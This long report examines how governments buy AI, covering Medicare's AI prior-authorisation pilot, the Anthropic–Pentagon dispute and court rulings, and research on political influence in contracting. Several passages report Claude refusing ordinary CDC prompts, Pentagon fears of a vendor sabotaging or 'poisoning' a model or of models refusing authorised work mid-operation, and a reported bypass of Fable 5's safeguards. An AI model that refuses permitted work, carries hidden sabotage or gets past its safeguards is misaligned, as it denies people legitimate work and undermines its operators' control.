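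The way the US government funds Medicaid may also discourage states from hiring experts. The federal government pays 90% of the cost of developing these systems and 75% of the cost of running them. Kentucky's change cost a little under $150 an hour. At that rate, an engineer who found 10% of Georgia's 104,000 hours to be unnecessary would save about $1.56 million. If the federal government had been paying 90% of the bill, Georgia would keep only $156,000 of that. If the engineer cost $250,000 a year, taxpayers as a whole would gain a lot, but the state would lose money unless federal funds also covered part of the salary.

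### Whether competent buyers get better results

These cases can't show what better staff would have achieved, since nobody can rerun the Air Force project with a different team. Two large studies provide better evidence of how much staff quality matters, though neither is about AI.

In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020) studied US federal contracts for services and construction work. They measured each office's competence with a survey of federal employees. Competent offices may get the hardest contracts, so simply comparing offices could be misleading. The researchers therefore used employee deaths, which reduce an office's competence for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of its contracts.

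"Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes" found that greater competence in US federal procurement offices reduced delays, cost overruns and renegotiations. If every office were as competent as NASA, which is in the top tenth, delays on the contracts in the study would fall by a total of 4.8 million days and cost overruns by $6.7 billion. The study used employee deaths to estimate the effect of competence, but a death can disrupt an office in ways that have little to do with lost skill. Cooperation within the office seemed to explain much of the effect, so hiring a few brilliant engineers may not be enough.

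Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, compared the prices Russian public bodies paid for the same product, using 16 million purchases made between 2011 and 2015. Some officials bought for more than one organisation, so the researchers could separate the official's effect on price from the organisation's. Officials and organisations together accounted for about 60% of the variation in price. Effective buyers made it cheaper for companies to prepare and submit bids.

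The Russian study also tested a rule that favoured domestic manufacturers. Under the rule, less effective buyers attracted fewer bidders and paid higher prices, but the opposite happened with effective buyers. A procurement rule can therefore help one agency and harm another, depending on how effective their buyers are.

Both studies measure how well officials buy things in general. Judging an AI system also takes technical knowledge, and its quality is harder to compare than that of standard goods. This probably makes a competent buyer more valuable, but the studies don't test that, and they don't show that outsourcing makes buyers less competent. They give good reason to think that an agency that loses its skilled buyers will make worse purchases.

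### Rebuilding expertise inside government

Toh and Mullins want the US military to rebuild its ability to develop and oversee AI, especially the data systems behind it, and to accept the inefficiency and upfront cost. They would still let it buy commercial technology. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* makes the opposing case that an agency building its own platform will probably fail without enough expertise and money. To avoid lock-in, its teams may spend so long on infrastructure that they neglect the applications people need.

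Two government chatbots give some support to the second view. The US Air Force developed NIPRGPT, an assistant similar to ChatGPT, with outside help. It retired NIPRGPT at the end of 2025, soon after the Pentagon introduced a site offering commercial models. In Britain, the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence built Redbox, an assistant for summarising documents and drafting text, but stopped developing it once civil servants could use commercial assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot.

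Before they closed, both tools gave staff a secure assistant when they had few approved alternatives, and the people who built them learned what such a product should do. But a small public team can't easily keep up with companies that release new models every few months, and staff will want the better product. General-purpose assistants are probably the worst thing for a government to build itself, because so many companies sell them. The case for in-house work is stronger for a tool like Consult, the same incubator's software for public consultations, because few companies have a reason to make one and it mostly requires knowledge of how government works.

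Pay makes it hard for governments to recruit the people needed for either kind of project. The US government announced the Tech Force in December 2025, nine months after closing 18F. It planned to hire about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two years at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Leading AI companies can pay experienced engineers several times as much. The programme's partners include Palantir, OpenAI and other vendors, and some recruits may later work for the companies whose products they helped assess.

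The cost is small compared with what the government spends on AI. Salaries for 1,000 people at $200,000 each would total $200 million a year, or about 7% of the average yearly obligations in the latest Brookings count of AI contracts. The two-year term is a bigger drawback, because many recruits will leave soon after they have learned how their agency works. The Air Force logistics project had a similar problem with its programme managers.

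An agency may get more independence for its money by hiring people to judge AI systems than by hiring people to build them. GSA's USAi platform, which offers agencies several companies' models in one place, involves some of both. GAO reports that GSA runs its own tests on the models over time and limits vendors' access to employees' chats. GSA also pays by usage because it expects most employees to use the platform only lightly. Agencies still rely on outside companies for the models, but GSA can add a new model without building one, and it has its own test results when a vendor asks for a higher price.

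## Who decides how the AI may be used

Since January 2026, six technology companies have screened some requests for treatment under Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people and some people with disabilities. Medicare had always checked bills against its coverage rules, but for most procedures doctors didn't need permission in advance. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes the pilot that changed this, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR). Doctors in six states (Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington) must now get approval before performing any of more than a dozen procedures. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, invited the companies to use AI.

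CMS chooses the procedures, sets the coverage rules and requires a human clinician to review every denial. The vendor runs the software, judges whether a patient's records satisfy the rules and largely determines how long the doctor waits. Its pay depends on what GAO called "requests that did not result in a paid claim", so it can earn a share of what Medicare doesn't spend. If a patient wins on appeal, the vendor loses its payment for that case.

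The appeal rule weakens the vendor's incentive to refuse too many requests, but only to the extent that patients appeal. Suppose a vendor earns 10% of the spending it prevents (an invented rate) and wrongly refuses 100 requests for a $5,000 procedure, earning $50,000. If 20 of the patients appeal and win, it gives up $10,000 and keeps $40,000.

Doctors in the six states have performed fewer of the procedures. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study in the medical journal JAMA by researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota. Relative to other states, epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% in the first six months, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Services outside the pilot did not change significantly, which suggests that WISeR caused the drop. The data include patients without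 Medicare, so the drop among Medicare patients may have been larger.

Most experts consider these procedures poor value, though some patients benefit from them. The study counts procedures and can't show how many of the missing ones patients needed. Officials say the reviews can reduce fraud and contain costs. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) quotes doctors and patients calling the trial "horrendous". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records. Its article *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and denials in the first 1,000 pages, along with reports of harm to patients.

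EFF wants stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government, so it is not a neutral source, but CMS also had complaints. Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six vendors about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned, and it demanded corrective action. The agency could therefore see within weeks what its vendors were doing and had the authority to object. But it had still given them the first decision on each request, and its letters did little for patients who had already waited.

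### How a vendor can control a running service

The WISeR vendors have operational power because CMS hired them to make decisions. A company that only supplies a model can also affect how a service runs, first through its usage policy, the contract terms that list what customers may not do with the product. This control can be weak. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) examines the policy that Anthropic applied to military use of Claude. The policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see the military's prompts, so it relied on the customer to keep to the contract.

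Refusals built into a model are harder for a customer to ignore. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the version for national security agencies. A general-purpose safeguard had unintentionally restricted the agency's work until Anthropic worked with the agency and its other suppliers to fix the problem. Nothing in the court record suggests that the agency thought the limits were malicious or was unhappy with the solution.

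A vendor can also change a service by updating its model, because the new version may refuse different requests or make different mistakes. If the vendor retires the old version, the agency has to test the replacement on the vendor's schedule.

How much control the vendor has depends on where the model runs. Anthropic can't alter or shut down the copies of Claude in military systems after delivery. To update one, it has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before approving. An agency that uses a model on the vendor's servers usually has less protection, since the vendor can suspend access or replace the model.

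### What a government can do in return

A government's simplest response is to stop buying. American contracts usually let an agency end the work for its own convenience, although it may have to pay some of the vendor's costs. The agency can also exclude a company from future contracts. It normally gives the company notice and a chance to respond, because exclusion can do far more damage than losing one contract.

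Congress created a faster procedure in 2010 for threats to sensitive military systems. Section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier to reduce the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" such a system. The secretary must first consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. A separate supply-chain law, section 4713, provides another way to exclude suppliers.

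The Defense Production Act would let a government that couldn't replace a vendor try to force that vendor to supply its product. Platformer, a technology newsletter, describes the act as a Korean War-era law designed to compel factories.

Legislation has the broadest reach because a law can ban or permit a use no matter which vendor supplies the model. If Congress outlawed fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon couldn't avoid the ban by switching vendors. But passing such a law takes time and a majority, so officials and vendors often settle these questions in contracts.

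### The two uses that Anthropic refused

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare applied throughout.

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's site for commercial AI models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law predated what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another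 vendor.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that other vendors had never raised such concerns. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

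Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. His department's formal justification was a four-page memo dated 2 March, the next business day.

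In the memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also accused the company of seeking "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic had said the Pentagon would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of its two limits. That would have been a serious constraint if officials had needed an exception in combat. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Michael kept negotiating, and on 4 March he wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

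### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on both supply-chain laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Lin (2026) issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that restored the earlier position but still allowed the Pentagon to change vendors lawfully. If officials worried about the chain of command, she wrote, the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the decision "a disgrace".

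Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. By then the government no longer argued that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, but that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests new versions before using them, and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She concluded that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

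The federal appeals court in Washington heard the case under section 4713 and came to the opposite conclusion. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk" to one company and was reluctant to manage military purchasing during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

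Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He also took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The majority rejected the claim of retaliation.

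The courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about how much evidence the government needs. Katsas accepted a reasonable fear about future models, whereas Lin wanted some sign that Anthropic would sabotage one. Testing doesn't fully settle the matter, since no test can cover every situation in a war, but that limit applies to every vendor's models, including those that replaced Claude.

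On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

### Why civilian agencies can still buy Claude

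In May 2026, Denford and colleagues at Brookings wrote that the supply-chain label had effectively ended Anthropic's federal work, even outside the Pentagon. Five months later, GSA announced its discount on Claude for all agencies. Wilkinson reported at the time that Anthropic's relations with officials outside the Pentagon seemed solid.

The ban on civilian use took effect but didn't last long. Within days of Trump's order, GSA removed Claude from its USAi platform, the Treasury stopped using it and the Department of Homeland Security planned to block it with firewalls. Those agencies were following the president's order rather than the section 3252 label, which doesn't stop other departments from buying Claude. Lin's injunction blocked the order starting on 2 April. The September ruling upheld only the Pentagon's designation under section 4713.

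| Measure | What it covered | Position on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's order | All federal agencies | Lin blocked it in March and ruled against it in August |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Lin blocked it in March and ruled against it in August |
| Section 3252 designation | The Pentagon's national security systems | Lin struck it down in August |
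| Section 4713 designation | Supplies to the Pentagon | Appeals court upheld it in September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Some agencies had also not made a final decision to stop using Claude. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, had announced that it would disable Claude, but Lin found too little evidence that this decision was final. This helps explain how the department could seek to continue its "existing Claude deployment" in October.

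Lin did reject Anthropic's argument that the order exceeded the president's constitutional authority. A future president might therefore be able to order agencies to drop a vendor if the reason were not retaliation and the vendor had a fair chance to respond.

### A company's veto or a government's punishment

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) supported the government in the appeals court. Joel Thayer, a lawyer there, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance, but they can't remove Amodei. Toh and Mullins quote Michael as similarly saying that one private company shouldn't control the military's rules and policies.

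This argument has force even though Anthropic couldn't switch Claude off. A department that obeys its contracts has to obey a usage policy, and officials can't always predict which lawful uses they will need. If several vendors imposed the same limit, they could in effect ban something that Congress had chosen to allow. Anthropic's claim that existing law doesn't deal properly with AI surveillance is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but it is less clear why a vendor should fill the gap.

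On the other reading, Anthropic offered a product on certain terms and the government was free to reject them. The two limits predated the military's reliance on Claude, so Anthropic wasn't using that reliance to extract something new. The government demanded different terms and backed the demand with a threat to Anthropic's business with other customers, some of it unrelated to the military. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the $200 million contract.

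Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the September decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but trade associations for government contractors also told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment.

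Both readings can be partly right. The Pentagon had a reasonable case for insisting on control over lawful military uses, and it could have acted on that case by choosing another vendor. Barring contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work did not give commanders more control. The ban on civilian agencies using Claude is also hard to explain as protection for military operations.

### How much the Pentagon depended on Claude

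The Pentagon had other vendors to turn to. OpenAI announced an agreement with it on the day of the ban. In a memo to staff, Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed the agreement's safety measures as "safety theater". Toh and Mullins report that the Pentagon has since made deals with other AI companies that appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. When competitors will accept a buyer's terms, a vendor that refuses them loses the work, and its usage policy no longer limits the buyer.

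The Pentagon found it harder to remove Claude than to sign with its rivals. Claude was the first of the leading AI models on the military's classified networks, and its users had built it into important systems. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days from 5 March to remove it. In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote that the military was still struggling to do so, and that it was unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement. High switching costs could explain the delay, but some users may also have preferred Claude, and the March injunction may have made removing it seem less urgent.

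This dependence gave Anthropic little leverage. The Pentagon could keep running the copies it had, and Amodei had offered to help with the move. Anthropic could have refused to supply newer models, but that would have hurt the military slowly, if at all. If Claude had run only on servers that Anthropic controlled, a threat to cut off access would have been much more serious.

The government found it harder to do without Anthropic's newest model. In April, as the appeals court left the Pentagon's designation in force, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. White House officials soon met Amodei to discuss working together. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began to deploy the model. A government can punish a vendor and still want its product, and officials will find ways to buy it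 if no other vendor sells anything as good.

That gives a vendor some power over its terms, though the state may compel the vendor instead of making a better offer. Hegseth had already mentioned the Defense Production Act. It is hard to know how an order under that act would have worked with a company that objected, because keeping a model useful takes skilled people who can resign.

### Losing access across borders

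Governments outside the United States face another risk, because their vendors must obey American orders. On 12 June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In a statement reproduced in Daring Fireball's *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the company said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

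Anthropic said the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) cites an Axios report that the White House acted after an urgent warning from Amazon. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. If the warning was right, officials had reason to act fast, but they could still have explained the problem to the company they expected to solve it.

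The Economist's *Donald Trump’s blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026) described America's closest allies as "shellshocked". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration among technology and security companies four days after the order. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, objected mainly to the lack of any rules for switching off such a model.

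A foreign government can't solve this problem by negotiating a better usage policy. If the British government had run its GOV.UK assistant on Fable 5 (nothing suggests it did), the model would have gone offline even if the contract had promised uninterrupted service and Anthropic had wanted to provide it. Britain could at most have claimed compensation, and contracts often excuse a vendor that stops work on government orders. The assistant could have kept running on an older Claude model if officials had already tested one. A second American vendor would also have helped in this case, since the order named only Anthropic's models, but a wider order could have reached both companies.

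## Whether political influence wins contracts

Anthropic lost military work because of its dispute with the Pentagon, even though the defense secretary admired its product. People who worry about government purchasing are usually concerned about the opposite case, in which a vendor wins work because it has donated to politicians, hired lobbyists or recruited former officials. Economists and political scientists have looked for this effect in many kinds of contract and disagree about how much such connections are worth.

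### What would count as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, propose a demanding test for claims that an industry has captured its regulator. The test also works for agencies and their vendors. Anyone who alleges capture should first say what the public interest required, precisely enough that evidence could prove them wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the vendor's, that the vendor wanted this shift, and that the vendor did something that plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

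Suppose a benefits agency pays $12 million for a claims assistant when a rival vendor offered one for $10 million that did equally well in the agency's own trials. If the public interest lies in buying the cheapest system that passes those trials, the agency overpaid by $2 million. But the officials may have misread the results. Showing capture would require evidence such as a minister's adviser intervening after a call from the winning vendor.

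A vendor's gain from a contract doesn't show that political influence won it, since every contract benefits the company that wins it. Talk of influence doesn't show this either. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney told a railroad president that the new federal railroad commission would come to see things the industry's way. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof of regulatory capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only a prediction by one man with a stake in the outcome.

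Few cases could pass this test, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls exceptionally demanding because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss think the American case that comes closest is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to decide which airlines could enter the market, but they find the proof incomplete even there. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture, but they think false accusations are the more common mistake.

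They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than if the policy didn't exist, from weak capture, which only reduces the policy's benefit. An agency that overpays a well-connected vendor for a useful service is at most weakly captured, so it should fix its purchasing and keep the service.

### Donations and the terms of contracts

Companies that donate to politicians tend to be large, and large companies win more contracts anyway. Researchers therefore look for events that change a company's connections without changing the company itself. Brogaard, Denes and colleagues (2021), in *Political Influence and the Renegotiation of Government Contracts*, used the sudden deaths and resignations of local politicians. If a firm gets worse terms after its contact dies or resigns, its size or skill can't easily explain the change.

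Researchers found that politically connected firms bid low at first and then renegotiated the price, the deadlines and the incentives in their favour. The pattern held across industries and types of contract. For example, a connected firm might win by bidding 90 against a rival's 100, then obtain an increase of 25, so that the agency pays 115. Someone who checked only the award would see that the lowest bidder won and would miss the increase.

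Contracts are often modified after signing, so renegotiation alone is not suspicious. *Political Influence and Government Investment* (2016), an earlier paper by the same team, Brogaard, Denes and Duchin, covers 82,771 US federal contracts that went to 931 listed companies between 2001 and 2010. Agencies modified 72.8% of them after signing, and the average value grew from $4.0 million to $12.1 million. Low entry bids can also occur without political influence. In the two-period model, vendors bid low whenever they expect lock-in, and AI developers may have made their $1 offers for the same reason. The 2021 study adds that connected firms seem better able to win the later increase.

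The 2016 paper compared companies that had donated to the winners of close elections with companies that had donated to the losers, on the reasoning that luck largely decides such races. When one more politician it had donated to won, a company became 2.0% more likely to receive a contract, and its contracts were $11.7 million larger at signing. The company was also 1.9% more likely to get a later increase in the contract's value and 2.1% more likely to get a contract with weak monitoring. These effects on the odds are small, but they were 2.9 to 7.0 times larger when the politician sat on a congressional committee with a key role in allocating contracts.

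Donations may also affect how much competition a vendor faces. Fazekas, Ferrali and Wachs (2022), in *Agency Independence, Campaign Contributions, and Favoritism in US Federal Government Contracting*, matched about 441,000 federal contracts from 2004 to 2015, each worth more than $180,000, with donations by companies' employees. No database records favouritism, so they built a risk index from seven warning signs. The signs that count most are no public notice, a procedure without full competition, direct negotiation with a preselected vendor, and a single bid.

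The researchers adjusted for the buying office, the state, the type of product and the congressional term. An increase in a firm's donations from $1,000 to $5 million was associated with a rise of 0.27 standard deviations in the index. If the scores followed a bell curve, that would move a contract from the middle of the ranking to about the 61st percentile. There was no such association for donations below about $11,400.

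Fazekas and colleagues expected donations to matter most where the president has most control, because political appointees can pressure the career officials who run a purchase. The results are mostly consistent with this. Large donations to the president's party were associated with an extra 0.32 standard deviations of risk in executive departments, compared with more independent agencies, though this estimate falls just short of conventional statistical significance. Donations to the president's party also appeared to matter more than donations to the opposition, but chance could explain that difference.

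They found a more telling pattern around $12.5 million. Above that value, a senior official, usually a political appointee, has to approve any purchase that avoids competition. Donors' contracts clustered just above the threshold, despite the extra scrutiny there, while other firms' contracts did not. The researchers infer that some appointees have budgets set high enough that the purchase needs their approval. They saw no such clustering at $650,000, where the extra approval usually comes from career officials.

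They also report that risk fell above the $12.5 million line for firms that hadn't donated but not for donors. That result is weaker, because the estimate for donors is too imprecise to rule out an equally large fall.

On the capture test, this study has good evidence that vendors acted, some evidence of a shift in their favour, and less evidence that the public lost out. An agency may receive a single bid because only one company makes what it needs, and Kang and Miller's work on federal contracts suggests that a lack of rival bidders can cost the government less than one might think.

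### Lobbying and the surge in defence spending

After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the start of the war in Afghanistan, US defence contracts grew from $170 billion in fiscal 2002 to $212 billion in fiscal 2003. No company could have lobbied for this increase in advance. Ağca and Igan (2023), in *The Lion's Share*, asked which firms received the extra money. In a summary of the work, Ağca and Igan give these increases in defence contracts:

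| Type of connection | Firms with it | Firms without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 47% | 11% |
| Campaign donations | 40% | 12% |
| Board members with Pentagon ties | 55% | 14% |

If two firms had started with equal contracts, the one that lobbied would have ended up with about a third more in contracts (1.47 / 1.11 = 1.32). For a typical firm with $1.9 million in contracts before the surge, the difference came to about $660,000.

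Ağca and Igan found that lobbying was associated with larger gains among smaller firms and firms with poor operating results. This is nearly the reverse of what we would expect if firms that lobby were also better at expanding quickly in a war. The gains were also larger where contracts received less scrutiny. These findings make merit a less likely explanation, but Ağca and Igan say they can't establish a causal link from their data. A lobbyist may also have told the Pentagon something useful about a small company that it would otherwise have overlooked.

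### Why share prices hardly move

If donations regularly bought valuable favours, a company's shares should rise when a candidate it funded wins. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch describe how they tested this with nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies over more than three decades. They looked at companies that had donated to one candidate, but not the opponent, in a very close race. The companies' shares did no better when that candidate barely won than when the candidate barely lost.

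They found the same for large and small firms, for Senate races and governors' races, and before and after the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision loosened the rules on political spending. Because very close elections may be unusual, they also used betting odds to follow Senate campaigns day by day, and again found little sign of a benefit. They could rule out an average gain of more than 0.3% of a company's value from one more winning candidate. Spenkuch told Kellogg Insight (2017) that the connections "don't seem to be reflected in the company's value".

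This need not contradict the contract studies, because 0.3% of a $10 billion company is $30 million. That is a ceiling, and the true average may be zero. Still, a favour worth $30 million in profit would be very large, since a company earning a 10% margin on government work (an invented figure) would need $300 million in extra contracts to make it.

At the same margin, the extra $11.7 million that Brogaard and colleagues found in connected firms' contracts yields a profit of about $1.2 million. That is roughly 0.01% of the company's value, too little for any study of share prices to detect. A donation can therefore change who wins a contract, and matter a good deal to the agency that signed it, without a visible gain for the donor's shareholders.

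The two kinds of study also measure different things. Share prices reflect the vendor's gain, which may be smaller than the public's loss. If a connected firm wins a contract and then does the work inefficiently, taxpayers pay more but the firm keeps little of the extra money.

*The Value of Corporate Political Connections* (2018) is harder to reconcile with the null finding. It found that companies lost an average of 0.60% of their equity value within a week of the sudden death of a member of Congress to whom they had donated. That is twice the ceiling from the study of close elections. Perhaps the results differ because a member who dies in office may have spent years gaining influence over budgets, while someone who barely wins a seat may have little. The 2016 paper's larger effects for members of important committees fit this explanation but don't prove it.

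Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch's result is good evidence that companies can't generally buy policy with donations, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a particular vendor used its connections to win a particular contract.

### Former officials on the payroll

A vendor can also hire people who used to work for its customer. The Air Force official Darleen Druyun, for example, inflated the price of a deal to lease aircraft from Boeing, which later hired her. She pleaded guilty to a corruption felony and was sentenced to nine months in jail. Many other former officials are useful to vendors simply because they understand how a complicated customer works.

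Emery and Faccio (2024), in *Exposing The Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, used timing to separate these motives. A company that hires an official as a reward should receive its contracts before the hire, while one that wants the official's knowledge should benefit afterwards. They traced the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 firms between 2000 and 2018. At more than half of the firms, at least one of these people had worked at a US executive agency.

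In the years after a firm hired someone who had left an agency within the past two years, its chance of winning a contract from that agency was 74% to 87% higher than it had been three or more years before the hire. This supports the knowledge explanation. However, the chance was already 75% higher in the year before the hire, as one would expect if the job were a reward for contracts. Emery and Faccio doubt the reward explanation because the earlier rise wasn't linked to the most powerful officials, such as presidential appointees. They also note that a firm that has just won a contract may hire someone to help carry it out.

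Their "knowledge" explanation also includes personal connections, so the timing test can't separate skill from access. Firms gained nothing from officials who had left government more than two years earlier, which is weak evidence for access. General skill in handling contracts should last longer than two years, while contacts change jobs and inside information becomes outdated. But half of the people in this group had been out of government for 14 years or more, long enough for skills to fade too.

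After hiring a former official, firms were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and the price increases were 24% larger. This effect appeared mostly in simple contracts, though it should have been strongest in complex ones if the new recruits were mainly helping their firms do difficult work. The firms seem to have become better at dealing with the agency rather than at doing the work, and taxpayers didn't benefit.

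In a later article, *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (2025), Emery and Faccio put the cost at nearly $30 billion from 2000 to 2018, or about $1.6 billion a year. That is roughly 0.4% of federal procurement, which Brogaard and colleagues report averaged $411 billion a year in the 2000s.

Family ties are better evidence of access, because a relative's new job doesn't usually improve a company's product. *Political Connections and Misallocation of Procurement Contracts*, a study of Ecuador, followed firms whose owners, or owners' siblings, started working in the public sector for the first time. The firms' chance of winning a contract in a given year rose by 2.8 percentage points, from a base of 20%.

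A former official may also bring a company confidential information. The Government Accountability Office found that Booz Allen Hamilton, one of the firms that dominate federal AI contracts by value, had improperly used information from two recently retired Navy officers to win a $372 million contract, according to *The Bunker*, a newsletter from POGO, a group that investigates government waste. Hepburn & Sons, another company involved, told POGO in *Booz Allen Gets Its Hand Caught in the Revolving Door* that neither it nor its employees had obtained or passed on any non-public information about the award, and it asked the auditors to reconsider. If the finding is right, the competition was unfair even if no serving official favoured anyone.

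### Limits on contractors' donations

US law bars federal contractors from donating to candidates for federal office but lets their employees donate. Fazekas and colleagues counted employees' donations, so the favouritism risk they found arose while the ban was in force. Their study can't show what the ban achieves, because the ban applied to all contractors throughout the period. They also note that the 2018 federal budget stopped agencies from requiring bidders to disclose political donations, which makes it harder for contracting officers to notice patterns. They recommend protecting purchasing officials from political pressure, and think this may help even where campaign finance reform fails.

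Colombia provides better evidence on enforcement. *Pay-to-play* (Gulzar, Ladino and Riaño, 2025) linked donations in mayoral elections to municipal contracts. After an election, donors became 28% more likely to win contracts, and their contracts were 17% more valuable. Cost overruns were also more frequent and 9.2% larger. Colombia restricts contracts with donors in some circumstances, but enforcement is weak, and donors kept their advantages for up to eight years.

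The researchers then ran a randomised trial with the Inspector General's Office, journalists and two civil society groups. Six months after new mayors took office, some of them received a letter about the rules on donors. The researchers copied some letters to journalists, some to the Inspector General and some to nobody. They also attached to some letters a list of campaign donors in the municipality and their recent contracts.

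A letter reminding mayors of the rules had no effect on its own or when copied to journalists. Mayors changed their behaviour only when the letter went to the Inspector General and included a list of donors. In those municipalities, donors were 30% less likely to receive contracts than donors elsewhere, and their cost overruns were 6% lower. A rule on donations therefore seems to need both an authority that can punish mayors and information that makes violations easy to find. The letters did nothing about donors from earlier elections.

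Gulzar and colleagues also used a model to predict the effects of stricter rules, including a complete ban on donations, perfect enforcement of a ban on contracts for donors, and a waiting period between donating and bidding. In the model, all of them reduced favouritism, but none left the public better off overall, because some capable suppliers dropped out. I would give this prediction less weight than the trial, since it comes from a model of small Colombian municipalities. But a government that buys advanced AI from three or four companies should take the risk of losing capable suppliers seriously, because excluding even one would noticeably reduce competition.

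Companies can also replace donations with other ties. *The Economic Returns of Firms' Political Connections* (Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto, 2026) compared firms connected to narrow winners of Brazilian mayoral races in 2008 and 2012 with firms connected to narrow losers. Donors to a winner were 37% more likely to get municipal contracts. The increase was 38% for firms that had sold goods or services, such as fuel or printing, to the winner's campaign, and 20% for firms whose owners belonged to a party in the winning coalition.

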